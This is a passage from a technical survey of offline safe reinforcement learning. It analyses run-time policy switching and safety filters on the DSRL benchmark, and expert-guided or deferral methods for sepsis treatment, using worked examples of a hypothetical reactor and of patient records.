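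SPIBB and the shields also fix the probabilities of restricted actions exactly, which a term in the training loss does not. A run-time switch at least guarantees that the expert acts when the gate is fully open, and the formula with the expert as the reference then applies in any state space. Suppose the expert alone would lead to 0.5 discounted overheated minutes, and the learned policy acts in 95% of the visited states, adding an average cost of 0.001 each time. The gated policy's cost is then 0.5 + 100 × 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6. Neither the expert's cost nor the added cost comes from a count, so engineers would need to run the expert in a simulator to measure the first, and let the learned policy act once in each of many common states before the expert takes over to measure the second. The resulting bound would be only as reliable as the simulator is in states that the real plant has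 hardly ever visited.

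## Benchmark tests of policies that switch or filter actions at run time

The experiments on ExID and on shields built from a log reported returns but did not count unsafe events, so they can't show how much return a plant loses for each minute of overheating it avoids. Measuring that tradeoff requires tasks that record cost separately from reward. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of such tasks, called DSRL.

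### Scoring reward and cost separately

DSRL has 38 datasets, one per task, with over 75,000 recorded runs in total. Twenty-one of the tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots push boxes, press buttons or run under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet Safety Gym, where cars, drones and other agents travel along a corridor or around a circle. The other nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Every recorded step has both a reward and a cost. In the tasks with a speed limit, for example, the cost is 1 for each step above the limit and 0 otherwise.

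These logs differ greatly from a careful operator's because Liu and colleagues trained several algorithms online under a range of cost limits and kept a selection of runs, from overly cautious to very unsafe. The worst run in one of the car datasets has a total cost of 400.

The benchmark tests rescale the return so that 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. They divide the cost of a run by the cost limit, so a cost score of 1 or less counts as safe. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. The published scores are averages over the three limits.

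On the HalfCheetah dataset, a version of BCQ with a penalty for cost had the highest reward, 1.05, but the robot ran too fast and its cost was 18 times the limit. The constrained decision transformer (CDT), which predicts actions from the run so far and from targets for reward and cost, had a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 0.01.

Plain imitation can copy all the runs in the dataset or only those that meet the cost limit. Leaving out the unsafe runs lowered the cost, but the loss of reward ranged from nothing to more than half, depending on the task. For a four-legged running robot, the cost fell from 3.72 to 0.29 and the reward stayed at 0.98. For HalfCheetah, the cost fell from 13.1 to 0.54 and the reward from 0.97 to 0.88. In one of the driving tasks, the cost fell from 2.53 to 0.21 and the reward from 0.77 to 0.31.

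A policy can count as safe on average while exceeding some of the cost limits. Suppose its cost is always 17. Dividing that by limits of 10, 20 and 40 gives 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43, which average 0.99, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest limit by 70%. The limits are also generous by industrial standards, since a cost limit of 20 allows a robot to break the speed limit in 20 of its 1,000 steps.

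### Switching between a reward policy and a cost policy

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) tested a method called CAPS on DSRL in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. CAPS trains at least two policies on the same log. One is trained only to maximise reward, another only to minimise cost, and any others to balance the two. CAPS also trains a reward critic and a cost critic. The cost critic, Q_c(s,a), predicts the cost of the rest of the run if the agent takes action a now and then follows the cost-minimising policy.

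In each state, every policy proposes an action. CAPS keeps the actions that satisfy

cost so far + Q_c(s,a) ≤ limit

and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the reactor may overheat for 10 minutes per run and has already done so for 4. The reward policy proposes half-opening the coolant valve, which is predicted to add 7 minutes of overheating. The cost policy proposes opening it fully, which is predicted to add 2. Half-opening the valve would bring the total to 11 minutes, so CAPS opens it fully. CAPS would allow the half-open valve if the reactor had overheated for only 2 minutes, or if the engineers raised the limit to 20, which they could do without retraining anything.

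In CAPS, the cost policy serves as the safety expert, and the gate depends on predicted cost rather than on how rare the state is. As in the shield with a risk budget, past events count against the limit. But CAPS compares the limit with a single cost estimate and does not allow for error in it.

Chemingui and colleagues built one version of CAPS on IQL and another on SAC+BC, a close relative of TD3+BC. In their main tests, each version had two policies that shared most of a neural network. They compared CAPS with five other methods:

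- plain imitation of all the data
- BEAR-Lag, an offline method with an adjustable penalty on cost
- CPQ, which treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe
- COptiDICE, which reweights the logged data to satisfy the cost limit
- CDT, the only one of the five that can change its limit without retraining

With results averaged over the usual three limits, the IQL version of CAPS was safe on 34 of the 38 tasks and, by the paper's count, had the highest reward among safe methods on 18. The SAC+BC version was safe on 30 tasks and CDT on 19. These results are strong, but the count of 18 slightly overstates CAPS's advantage. On nine tasks none of the five baselines met the limit, so CAPS had the highest safe reward by default, even on a button-pressing task where its reward was −0.08.

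The researchers also counted safe tasks separately for each limit. In each pair, the smaller number is the limit for Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, and the larger number is the limit for Safety Gymnasium.

| Cost limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
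| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

At the strictest setting, the better version of CAPS failed on more than half the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers intended higher limits. Still, a plant that can tolerate only a few unsafe minutes is closer to the strictest setting than to the loosest.

The five baselines also don't include a method that imitates only safe runs. In Liu and colleagues' results, that method met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, almost as many as CAPS. Its average rewards in Safety Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive were 0.34, 0.52 and 0.18, compared with 0.36, 0.57 and 0.36 for CAPS. The figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that much of CAPS's safety came simply from having cost labels. Switching seems mainly to have increased reward in MetaDrive's driving tasks and made it possible to change the limit later.

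### What the guarantee requires

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost of the rest of a run:

expected cost ≤ max{lowest achievable cost, limit − cost so far} + (steps left) · ε

Here ε measures how much luck can matter in a single step. The states that might follow an action taken in a given state can differ in their lowest achievable cost, and ε is the largest such difference across all states and actions. It is zero if every action has only one possible outcome.

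The proof assumes that the cost critic is exact and that one of the policies achieves the lowest possible cost. It holds for any reward critic, however bad. Chemingui and colleagues say that bounded errors in the cost critic would be easy to include, and that ε is small in most of the benchmark tasks. In a real plant, ε may be large. If a pump has a tiny chance of failing in any given minute, and a failure leads to 20 overheated minutes even with the best response, then ε is about 20. Over a run of 1,000 minutes, the bound would then allow more than 20,000 overheated minutes, so it would guarantee nothing. Even an ε of 0.05 would add 50 minutes to the limit over the same run.

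The cost critic has to be more accurate than the reward critic. CAPS uses predicted rewards only to rank actions, so overestimating them all by the same amount doesn't change its choice. But it compares predicted costs with a fixed limit, so a uniform error in those could let an unsafe action through or block a safe one. When the researchers trained a separate cost critic for each policy, the estimates often exceeded the limit. CAPS then kept falling back on the action with the lowest predicted cost, and rewards dropped.

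### When the fallback is the weak point

Chemingui and colleagues also ran each policy by itself, so their results can be used to compare always deferring, never deferring and deferring only when the cost critic triggers it. The table gives four examples from the IQL version. Costs for the single policies are totals per run, while costs for CAPS are fractions of the limit.

| Task | Reward policy: reward | Reward policy: cost | Cost policy: reward | Cost policy: cost | CAPS: reward | CAPS: cost ÷ limit |
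|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 1.00 | 251 | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Car on a circle (Bullet) | 0.96 | 93 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Drone on a circle | 0.89 | 99 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Drone in a corridor | 0.57 | 32 | 0.37 | 72 | 0.47 | 2.19 |

In the first three tasks, switching earned 6%, 28% and 38% less reward than the reward policy. Using the cost policy throughout would have earned 14%, 91% and 78% less. This is good evidence for a gate, because switching avoided most of that loss while staying within the limits.

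In the corridor task, the cost policy was more dangerous than the reward policy, although it was trained only to reduce cost. CAPS exceeded the limit in four tasks, and in all four the cost policy alone had a cost of 29 to 72 per run, well above the tightest limit. In four other tasks, the cost policy was slightly above that limit. A switch can't be much safer than its fallback, and this fallback was trained on the same log as the policy it was supposed to correct.

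### Changing the action as little as possible

CAPS can only choose among the actions that its policies propose. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) instead starts from a single proposed action and moves it just far enough to be safe.

Their method needs a function ℓ(s) that is negative in unsafe states and otherwise gives the remaining margin. If the reactor must stay below 100 °C, ℓ could be 100 minus the temperature, which is 8 at 92 °C. A margin of 8 may still be too small, because a reactor with a lot of unreacted material can keep heating up even when the coolant valve is fully open. The method therefore learns a barrier function B, which looks ahead:

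B(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of B(s′)}

B is the smallest margin the reactor will reach if the valve is always in the best position. If the temperature peaks at 95 °C, B is 5. If it peaks at 103 °C, B is −3, so the state is already unsafe at 92 °C.

The maximum over actions is hard to compute offline because the log contains outcomes for only some of them. Tayal and colleagues replace it with an asymmetric average over logged transitions, borrowed from IQL. With their usual setting, τ = 0.9, underestimates are weighted nine times as heavily as overestimates of the same size. If two logged actions in the same state led to values of 6 and −3, the ordinary average would be 1.5 and the asymmetric average would be 5.1. Training also mixes in a little of ℓ at each step, because otherwise any sufficiently low constant would satisfy the equation.

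At run time, a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

(rate of change of B under the action) + B ≥ 0

B may therefore fall quickly when it is large, but hardly at all when it is near zero. Suppose B is 2 and changes by −5 + 4a per minute, where a is the opening of the coolant valve from 0 to 1. The condition then requires a to be at least 0.75, so the program raises a proposed 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves a proposed 0.9 unchanged. If B were 0.5, a would have to be at least 1.125, which is impossible. In that case the program allows the condition to be violated but penalizes the violation, and it opens the valve fully unless the penalty is very small.

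The filter needs a model of the plant to calculate the rate of change, and Tayal and colleagues learn this model from the log too. If the barrier and the derivatives are exact, a safe state leads to another safe state. They acknowledge that errors in either can break this guarantee, so the evidence for the learned version comes from experiments.

### Violations and task performance

In one experiment, a vehicle moving at constant speed had to steer around an obstacle. Plain imitation avoided a collision in 48.9% of episodes, and adding the filter raised this to 98.3%. The best competing method, FISOR, reached 95.8%. The vehicle stopped earning reward when it crashed, so the rise in average reward from 20.5 to 54.9 isn't evidence that a policy can be made safer without losing reward. The data came from random steering, which also makes this a favourable test. In a second task, with a boat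 on a drifting river, the filtered policy was safe in 97.6% of episodes, compared with 88.4% for the best alternative.

The five DSRL running tasks better test the trade-off between return and safety, because a robot can get higher returns by speeding. The filter had the lowest violation rate on all five, close to zero. With τ = 0.9, its average cost was 0.0 for Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, and its returns were 770, 680 and 792, respectively. On the same tasks, the cost policy from CAPS had returns of 486, 2,414 and 2,499, with costs of 8.6, 0.4 and 0.8 per run.

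If the two groups ran the tasks in the same way, removing the last violation or so per run lowered the return by about 70% for HalfCheetah and Ant. Part of that difference may come from the imitation policy that the filter was correcting. For Hopper, the filtered policy had a higher return and fewer violations.

A more cautious barrier, with τ = 0.5, also kept costs at 0.0 but reduced returns to 97 for Hopper and 100 for HalfCheetah. With τ = 0.99, some violations reappeared and returns were lower than at 0.9. As with the weight λ in ExID, finding the best τ required a simulator.

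### An earlier recovery policy

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, developed a simpler switch, RbSL, for robot arms that must reach different goals. One policy pursues the goal. If a cost critic predicts that this policy's next action will lead to a cost above a fixed limit, a recovery policy acts instead. Unlike CAPS, RbSL doesn't subtract the cost so far from the limit, and it doesn't check whether the recovery policy's action has a lower predicted cost than the action it replaces.

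Cao and colleagues train the recovery policy only on runs that incurred a cost by entering the unsafe area but still reached the goal. This is nearly the opposite of imitating only safe runs, but it makes sense for a fallback policy, which has to get the system out of unsafe states. Reactor operators may have few such runs to use as training data.

Cao and colleagues tested RbSL on simulated tasks in which an obstacle appeared at random positions. They report that it did much better than three goal-reaching methods and one safe offline method. They also ran it on a real Panda robot arm, making it the only method in this group tested on hardware. A robot arm beside an obstacle is a fairly forgiving case because, unlike an overheating reactor, it can usually stop without making the situation worse.

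### What an expert adds to cost labels

The fallbacks in CAPS and RbSL came from labelled data, so nobody had to supply a controller or a set of rules. Cost labels can also make a separate fallback unnecessary. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a method, O3SRL, that treats the task as a contest between two opposing aims. In the usual form of such a contest, the policy maximises

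return − λ · (cost − limit)

while a second process adjusts the price λ to make this quantity as small as possible. The price rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it has cost to spare. Suppose the limit is 10, and one policy earns 100 at a cost of 30 while another earns 85 at a cost of 5. At a price of 0.5 the reckless policy wins, by 90 to 87.5. At a price of 1 the cautious one wins, by 90 to 80.

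"Online" in the title means that the method updates this balance during training, which still uses only the fixed dataset. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the result is approximately optimal if the underlying offline learner is good enough. They report that on DSRL their method reliably kept to strict cost budgets and earned high rewards. CAPS was weakest under strict budgets, so an expert-guided method would have to beat theirs to justify the effort of building an expert.

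How informative the labels are depends on the accidents in the log. If a plant was run carefully and never overheated, every label is 0, and a cost critic that predicts 0 for every action fits the data perfectly. CAPS would then accept every proposed action and always follow the reward policy. An adjustable penalty weight would fall to zero for the same reason. DSRL can't reveal this weakness because its designers made sure that the logs contained many violations.

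An expert who knows that a half-open valve is dangerous at 92 °C can provide information that these labels lack. Tayal and colleagues' margin function provides some of this information, since it shows that 92 °C is closer to the limit than 75 °C even in a log without accidents. But writing that function also requires expert knowledge.

An informative experiment would keep CAPS's switching rule, replace its cost policy with a hand-built controller, and gradually remove violations from the log. If the expert is useful for the reasons given here, its advantage should grow as the violations disappear. Researchers would need to use the simulator to train the cost critic to predict what happens when the controller takes over.

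### Costs that nobody labelled

A simulator assigns cost only to events its designers anticipated. In the tests of single policies, one cost policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, had a cost of 0, but its episodes lasted only 7 of a possible 1,000 steps. The robot most likely fell almost immediately, and the task assigns cost for speeding but not for falling. In an easy driving task, another cost policy's episodes ended after 18 steps with a cost of 1, well within the limit of 10. CPQ met the cost limits in all nine driving tasks, but its reward was below zero in each.

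The reactor's labels have similar gaps. A filter that keeps opening the coolant valve fully may wear out the valve or strain the vessel with sudden temperature changes. If the log records only overheated minutes, a policy that does this would be classed as safe under every method described here. The engineer who wrote the emergency routine may have allowed for such damage, in which case the routine reflects harms that the labels omit.

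Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by changing up to 10% of the dangerous runs so that they appeared to have high rewards and low costs. Several methods performed worse. CPQ deteriorated drastically in Safety Gymnasium, with lower rewards and higher costs. In a plant, a faulty temperature sensor could cause the same kind of error.

Even the labelled results depend on details of the simulation. Safety Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym both have a task in which a car drives around a circle, with almost identical rules. The IQL version of CAPS met the cost limit in Bullet Safety Gym (0.65) but exceeded it in both Safety Gymnasium versions (1.51 and 1.55). Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in other methods and attributed it to the longer runs and shorter time steps in Safety Gymnasium. Changing how often a controller acts may therefore change how safe it is, even if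 the plant, the log and the cost limit stay the same.

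## Studies on patient records

*Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* (2023) points out that medical researchers have to both train and evaluate their policies entirely on past medical records. They can rarely run a finished policy in a simulator and count what goes wrong, the way benchmark researchers can.

In other respects, medicine suits expert guidance well, because a hospital already employs the expert. Clinicians made the decisions in the log and can also take over when the policy is unreliable, so the log contains data on the fallback. SPIBB's proof requires such data, which is usually missing when the fallback is a separately designed controller. Deferring to a clinician also has an advantage over copying old decisions, because a clinician at the bedside may notice things that the record omits.

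Most of the studies below concern sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. Every four hours, the policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data usually come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records.

### Judging a policy that nobody has run

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy produced. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain its most direct form, importance sampling, which gives each patient's record the weight

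w = product over t of π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the clinicians' behaviour policy. The estimate is the average of the patients' returns, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose clinicians give vasopressors to 90% of patients in a critical state, and each patient faces two such decisions. If the decisions are independent, about 810 of 1,000 patients receive the drug both times and 10 never receive it. For a policy that always gives the drug, the 810 matching records each have a weight of (1/0.9)², or 1.23. For a policy that always withholds it, only 10 records match, each with a weight of (1/0.1)², or 100. If eight of those 10 patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, and one more death would lower it to 70%. With five decisions per patient, a thousand records would probably contain no match for the policy that always withholds the drug.

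The estimate is therefore weakest for policies that differ most from what the clinicians did, which are the ones that could change outcomes most. It may also be biased, because the ten patients may have gone without the drug for looking healthier than their charts suggested. If so, their survival is poor evidence for withholding it from everyone.

Researchers measure the loss of information with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It is 10 for the ten equal weights above, and lower when a few records have most of the weight. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 for their policy on 500 sepsis patients. One patient had about two-thirds of the total weight.

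Lee et al. point out that this figure does not assess their own estimator, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). FQE trains a new critic for a fixed policy and needs no importance weights, but it has to extrapolate wherever the policy chooses treatments that clinicians rarely gave. The critic that trained the policy tends to overestimate the value of the policy's choices, so its estimates are usually less accurate than FQE's. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports that, in a study of stroke patients, estimates taken directly from such critics were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE.

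Another option is to build a model of patients from the records and simulate the policy in it. Gottesman and colleagues tried this with 19,275 sepsis patients, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted over time. The clinicians' policy was worth about 30, which matches the actual death rate of 21%. A policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50 for stays of average length. In the model, the learned policy was worth about 70, as if it saved every patient and also halved their stays. Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights, but their accuracy still depends on the effective sample size, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

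These weaknesses can hide dangerous policies. Gottesman and colleagues observed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the log received aggressive treatment and many died, so the untried alternative looked better. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains why importance sampling could favor such policies. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, while these policies would rarely choose to treat them. The records of treated patients who died therefore get weights near zero, and most of the bad outcomes contribute little to the estimate.

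### Departing from clinicians only when a test passes

Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, built the clinicians into training as the default. Their method, ESRL, first turns the records into a posterior distribution, which covers all the models of the disease that fit the data and gives more probability to those that fit better. It then draws several hundred models from this distribution and works backwards from the last decision to the first. In each state, it takes three steps:

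- Half of the models vote on the best treatment, assuming that ESRL makes all later decisions.
- The other half test the winner against the clinicians' most common treatment in that state. The test result is the share of models in which the winner is no better.
- If that share is below a chosen risk level α, the policy adopts the new treatment. Otherwise it keeps the clinicians' treatment.

Suppose that, for a single decision, 60 of 100 patients survived on the usual treatment and 4 of 5 on an alternative. If every survival rate was equally likely beforehand, the alternative is no better in about 24% of the sampled models, so it fails the test at a risk level of α = 0.05. If 400 of 500 patients had survived on the alternative, that share would be below 0.1% and the alternative would pass. Unlike a count-based gate, which depends only on the amount of data, this test also depends on the size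 of the apparent benefit. The risk level is also easier to interpret than the weight on a behaviour constraint.

The test depends on what the method assumes about untried treatments. Suppose only 4% of patients in some state survive on the usual treatment, and clinicians have never tried an alternative. Under the same uniform prior, the alternative is better in 96% of the models and passes at α = 0.05 with no data. The same error led other policies to withhold treatment from the sickest patients. A more pessimistic prior or a minimum number of observations would prevent it.

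Sonabend-W and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the return lost compared with an ESRL policy that knows the true model. Leaving out an unspecified constant, it is

τS√(AT·log(SAT))

for τ decisions per patient, S states, A treatments and T patients. In their sepsis study, these were 10, 1,000, 25 and about 13,000, so the expression is about 25 million. The total reward available was only about 130,000. The bound shows that the average loss per patient shrinks as the data grow, but it gives no useful limit for a dataset of this size.

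The simulated test was Riverswim, a toy task with a tiny, certain reward at one end of a river and a large, uncertain one at the other. ESRL did well whether the logged policy was consistent or noisy. When it was consistent, most competing methods failed because the log contained so little exploration. Plain imitation also did well, since the logged policy was already good. The test is therefore better evidence that ESRL avoids bad departures from that policy than that it finds good ones.

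On the MIMIC-III sepsis records, ESRL hardly departed from the clinicians' decisions, which is sensible for a safety method. By the study's estimates, standard Q-learning did far worse than the clinicians, and Sonabend-W and colleagues concluded that the data did not allow any policy to do better than the clinicians. However, the estimates came from ESRL's own sampled models and share their assumptions.

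ESRL also requires a finite set of states, so the researchers used 46 measurements per patient to define 1,000 clusters. The clustering can affect the learned policy more than the test does. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated a similar clustering, with 100 clusters and a different random start, the learned policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Handing over now or later

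ESRL settles its choices during training. In learning to defer, the learned policy stays fixed and a second rule decides when a human should take over. A simple version appears in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), which concerns single prescriptions. The reward for deferring is

r(defer) = r(doctor's action) + λ

where λ is a bonus that controls how often the algorithm defers. This works for a single decision whose alternatives all have known outcomes. In a longer illness, the harm from a late handover may appear only several decisions afterwards.

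Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring one step later. Their method, SLTD, estimates two values in each state. In one, the learned policy acts now; in the other, the clinician does. Both assume that SLTD's own rule decides who acts from the next step onwards. SLTD defers if

P(value if the policy acts now < value if the clinician acts now − c) > τ

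where c is the cost of calling the clinician and τ, here, is a probability threshold. As in ESRL, the probability is a share of models drawn from a posterior.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is starting to fall. The expected return is 8 if the clinician acts now, and 7 if the policy acts now and the clinician takes over at the next step. Subtracting c = 0.5 from 8 gives deferring now a value of 7.5, which is better than waiting. If waiting would still give 7.8, the policy should continue for another step. A rule based on immediate reward might not distinguish deferring from waiting in either case, because the patient is still stable. If the clinician is better by more than 0.5 in 70 of 100 sampled models and τ is 0.5, SLTD defers.

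Both values include later deferrals, so SLTD can detect the benefit of a treatment that works only if the expert stays in control for several steps, as was the case with the reactor's emergency cooling routine.

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD in an eight-state simulation, in a diabetes simulator with ten adolescent patients, and on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. Conditions changed over time in all three. The table gives average returns, without subtracting the penalty for deferral. The one-step version of SLTD considers only immediate reward.

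| Test | Learned policy alone | Expert alone | SLTD | Share of steps SLTD defers | One-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state simulation | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% | 5.6 |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% | 36.8 |
| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% | 9.7 |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% | 4.6 |

SLTD had a higher return than the expert alone in every test, although the margins of error overlap in the first HIV case. Looking ahead made little difference for diabetes, where treatments take effect quickly, but a large difference in the other tests. Using a single model instead of many sampled ones lowered the return from 14.8 to 9.3 in the first HIV case and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the second, but hardly changed the return in the two simulations. Allowing for errors in the model therefore seems to matter most with real records.

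The expert in the diabetes test was another learned policy, and in the first HIV case it was a switch to the second-line drugs that medical guidelines recommend. None of the experts was a clinician making live decisions. The HIV returns must be estimates, since no patient received treatment under SLTD. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the expert is better in some states, and that deferring to a biased expert produces biased decisions.

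### Keeping patients within the recorded range

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) present OGSRL in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. OGSRL uses clinicians' records to mark out a region of familiar states and treatments, and looks for the best policy within it. Unlike ESRL and SLTD, which decide between two sources of treatment, it has no separate expert and no handover. The researchers limit states as well as treatments because, they argue, a series of ordinary doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records barely cover.

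A classifier called the guardian outputs 0 for a familiar combination of state and treatment and 1 for an unfamiliar one. OGSRL maximises expected return while limiting the discounted number of unfamiliar steps. It also sets separate limits on two medical penalties, one for blood oxygen saturation below 92% and one for urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. The reward is the reciprocal of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24.

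Yan and colleagues prove that the policy keeps the patient within the familiar region for a chosen number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ − β. Here δ is the allowed chance that the classifier is wrong, and β the allowed chance that the patient leaves the region. The number of records required is

N > √[log(1/δ) / (2(α_c − α))]

where α_c − α is a safety margin in fitting the region. For δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, this gives 13 records, which is implausibly few for a region with 13 patient variables and two drug doses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, squares the margin instead of N and would require about 15,000. The published formula may therefore contain an error.

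A further theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, the policy meets the medical limits and comes close to the best return. If β and δ are both 5%, this lower bound is 70%. The limits apply to the average over patients, so the policy could meet them even if some patients do badly. The guarantee about the region assumes a classifier built from polynomials, but the experiments used a faster approximation based on the density of the data.

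The experiments used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The last three policies in the table learned by treating simulated patients. The simulator predicts a patient's next state by looking up similar cases in the records.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Mean reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 73.5 | 6.32% |
| CQL | 79% | 93.3 | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 91% | 110.3 | 5.53% |
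| Simulator-trained, medical costs only | under 0.1% | 7.7 | – |
| Simulator-trained, guardian only | 57% | 112.3 | 2.32% |
| Simulator-trained, guardian and medical costs (OGSRL) | 55% | 111.0 | 1.38% |

OGSRL's estimated mortality was 78% lower than the clinicians', and its reward was 51% higher. The policy trained without the guardian almost never agreed with the clinicians and earned very little reward. Adding the medical safety constraints lowered the reward by about 1% and the estimated mortality by about 40%. OGSRL also had the largest reduction in low urine output and the second-largest in low oxygen.

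The mortality figures are weak evidence that OGSRL would save lives. Yan and colleagues obtained them by running the policies in the same kind of simulator they had used to train OGSRL. If the policy learned to exploit an error in the simulator, the evaluation could count that as a success. The comparison also favours the simulator-trained policies over CQL, which learned from the log alone. A test that depended on matching real records would have had few matches to use. If OGSRL agrees with clinicians on 55% of decisions, independently each time, it would match all 13 decisions of a typical stay for only one or two of the roughly 3,800 patients in the test set.

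In the table, adding the guardian to CQL raised its reward but also its estimated mortality, from 4.86% to 5.53%. One possible reason is that the reward uses the reciprocal of the SOFA score. Lowering a score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5, while lowering it from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.01. A policy can therefore raise its reward by helping mildly ill patients slightly, even if it does worse for the sickest.

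The guardian provides no safety information about states missing from the records. If a patient arrives with an unusual combination of organ failures, the guardian classifies every treatment as unfamiliar and provides no basis for choosing among them. The two medical limits come from outside the data, but OGSRL applies them to predicted states. For an unusual patient, those predictions come from the most similar recorded patients, who may have had a different problem. The guardian may also reject a rare treatment that was right for an unusual patient, because its threshold excludes a chosen share of the clinicians' own decisions, starting with the least common.

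*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* applies a similar idea to patients coming off devices that support their circulation. The method discourages unfamiliar decisions and includes clinical knowledge in the reward. It earned 28% more reward than other offline methods, but that evaluation also relied on a learned model of the patient.

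### From better scores to less harm

Even a reliable estimate of return can be misleading if the reward mostly measures how ill patients were at the start. Rhee studied this in 44,894 stroke patients in Korea, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. Pre-treatment information explained about 70% of the variation in disability. With an added penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to improve on the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

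Rhee then replaced each patient's disability score with the difference between the actual and predicted scores, and adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way. Under this reward, a patient who was predicted to end at 4 on the disability scale but ended at 3 counts as a success, while one who was predicted to end at 1 and did counts as average. The apparent improvement fell to 0.0025, which is compatible with no improvement. The adjustment can also remove part of a real treatment effect, so Rhee describes it as a stress test, not as proof that the policy has no benefit. ESRL and OGSRL don't adjust their sepsis rewards this way, although both rewards depend heavily on how ill the patient already is.

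Some harms don't appear in the reward or the costs. Gottesman and colleagues mention that too much intravenous fluid can build up in the tissues and later damage organs. OGSRL's limits on oxygen and urine output might catch some of this damage, but neither limits fluid directly. Its simulations also last at most 20 four-hour steps, a little over three days, so later deaths don't count.

Records can still help rule out bad policies. Researchers can measure how often a policy disagrees with clinicians and for which patients, then ask specialists to review those cases. That would expose a policy that withholds treatment from the critically ill, even if its estimated return was high. Researchers could also run the policy on new patients without showing clinicians its recommendations, although this wouldn't reveal what would happen if anyone followed them.

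To show that a policy prevents deaths, researchers would need a trial in which some patients are treated under it. If OGSRL's estimate were right and mortality fell from 6.3% to 1.4%, a randomised trial with about 250 patients in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If mortality fell by only a tenth, each group would need more than 20,000 patients for the same chance.

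## Tests with faulty experts

A guided policy can go wrong because the gate calls the expert in the wrong states or because the expert acts badly once called. These errors need different fixes, so it helps to test them separately.

A gate that counts visits can make the first error in two ways. It can leave the learned policy in control in a common but dangerous state, such as when the vessel is at 75 °C, with 30,000 minutes logged, and holds so much unreacted material that a pump failure would quickly overheat it. It can also call the emergency cooling routine in a rare but harmless state, such as 60 °C after a cold delivery. The extra cooling from this deferral stalls the reaction without making the plant any safer.

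In an expert error, the gate calls the routine correctly but the routine does the wrong thing, so a better gate would not help. For example, the reactor is at 92 °C and heating up, so the gate should call the routine. But engineers tuned the routine when the cooling pipes were clean, and it opens the valve only 60% of the way. The pipes have since scaled up, and now only a fully open valve will cool the reactor.

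If a plant has 1,000 dangerous minutes, the gate catches 900 of them, and the expert handles 95% of those, then 45 failures come from the expert. Up to 100 more come from the minutes the gate misses, and even a perfect expert would not prevent those.

### A learner that depends on being rescued

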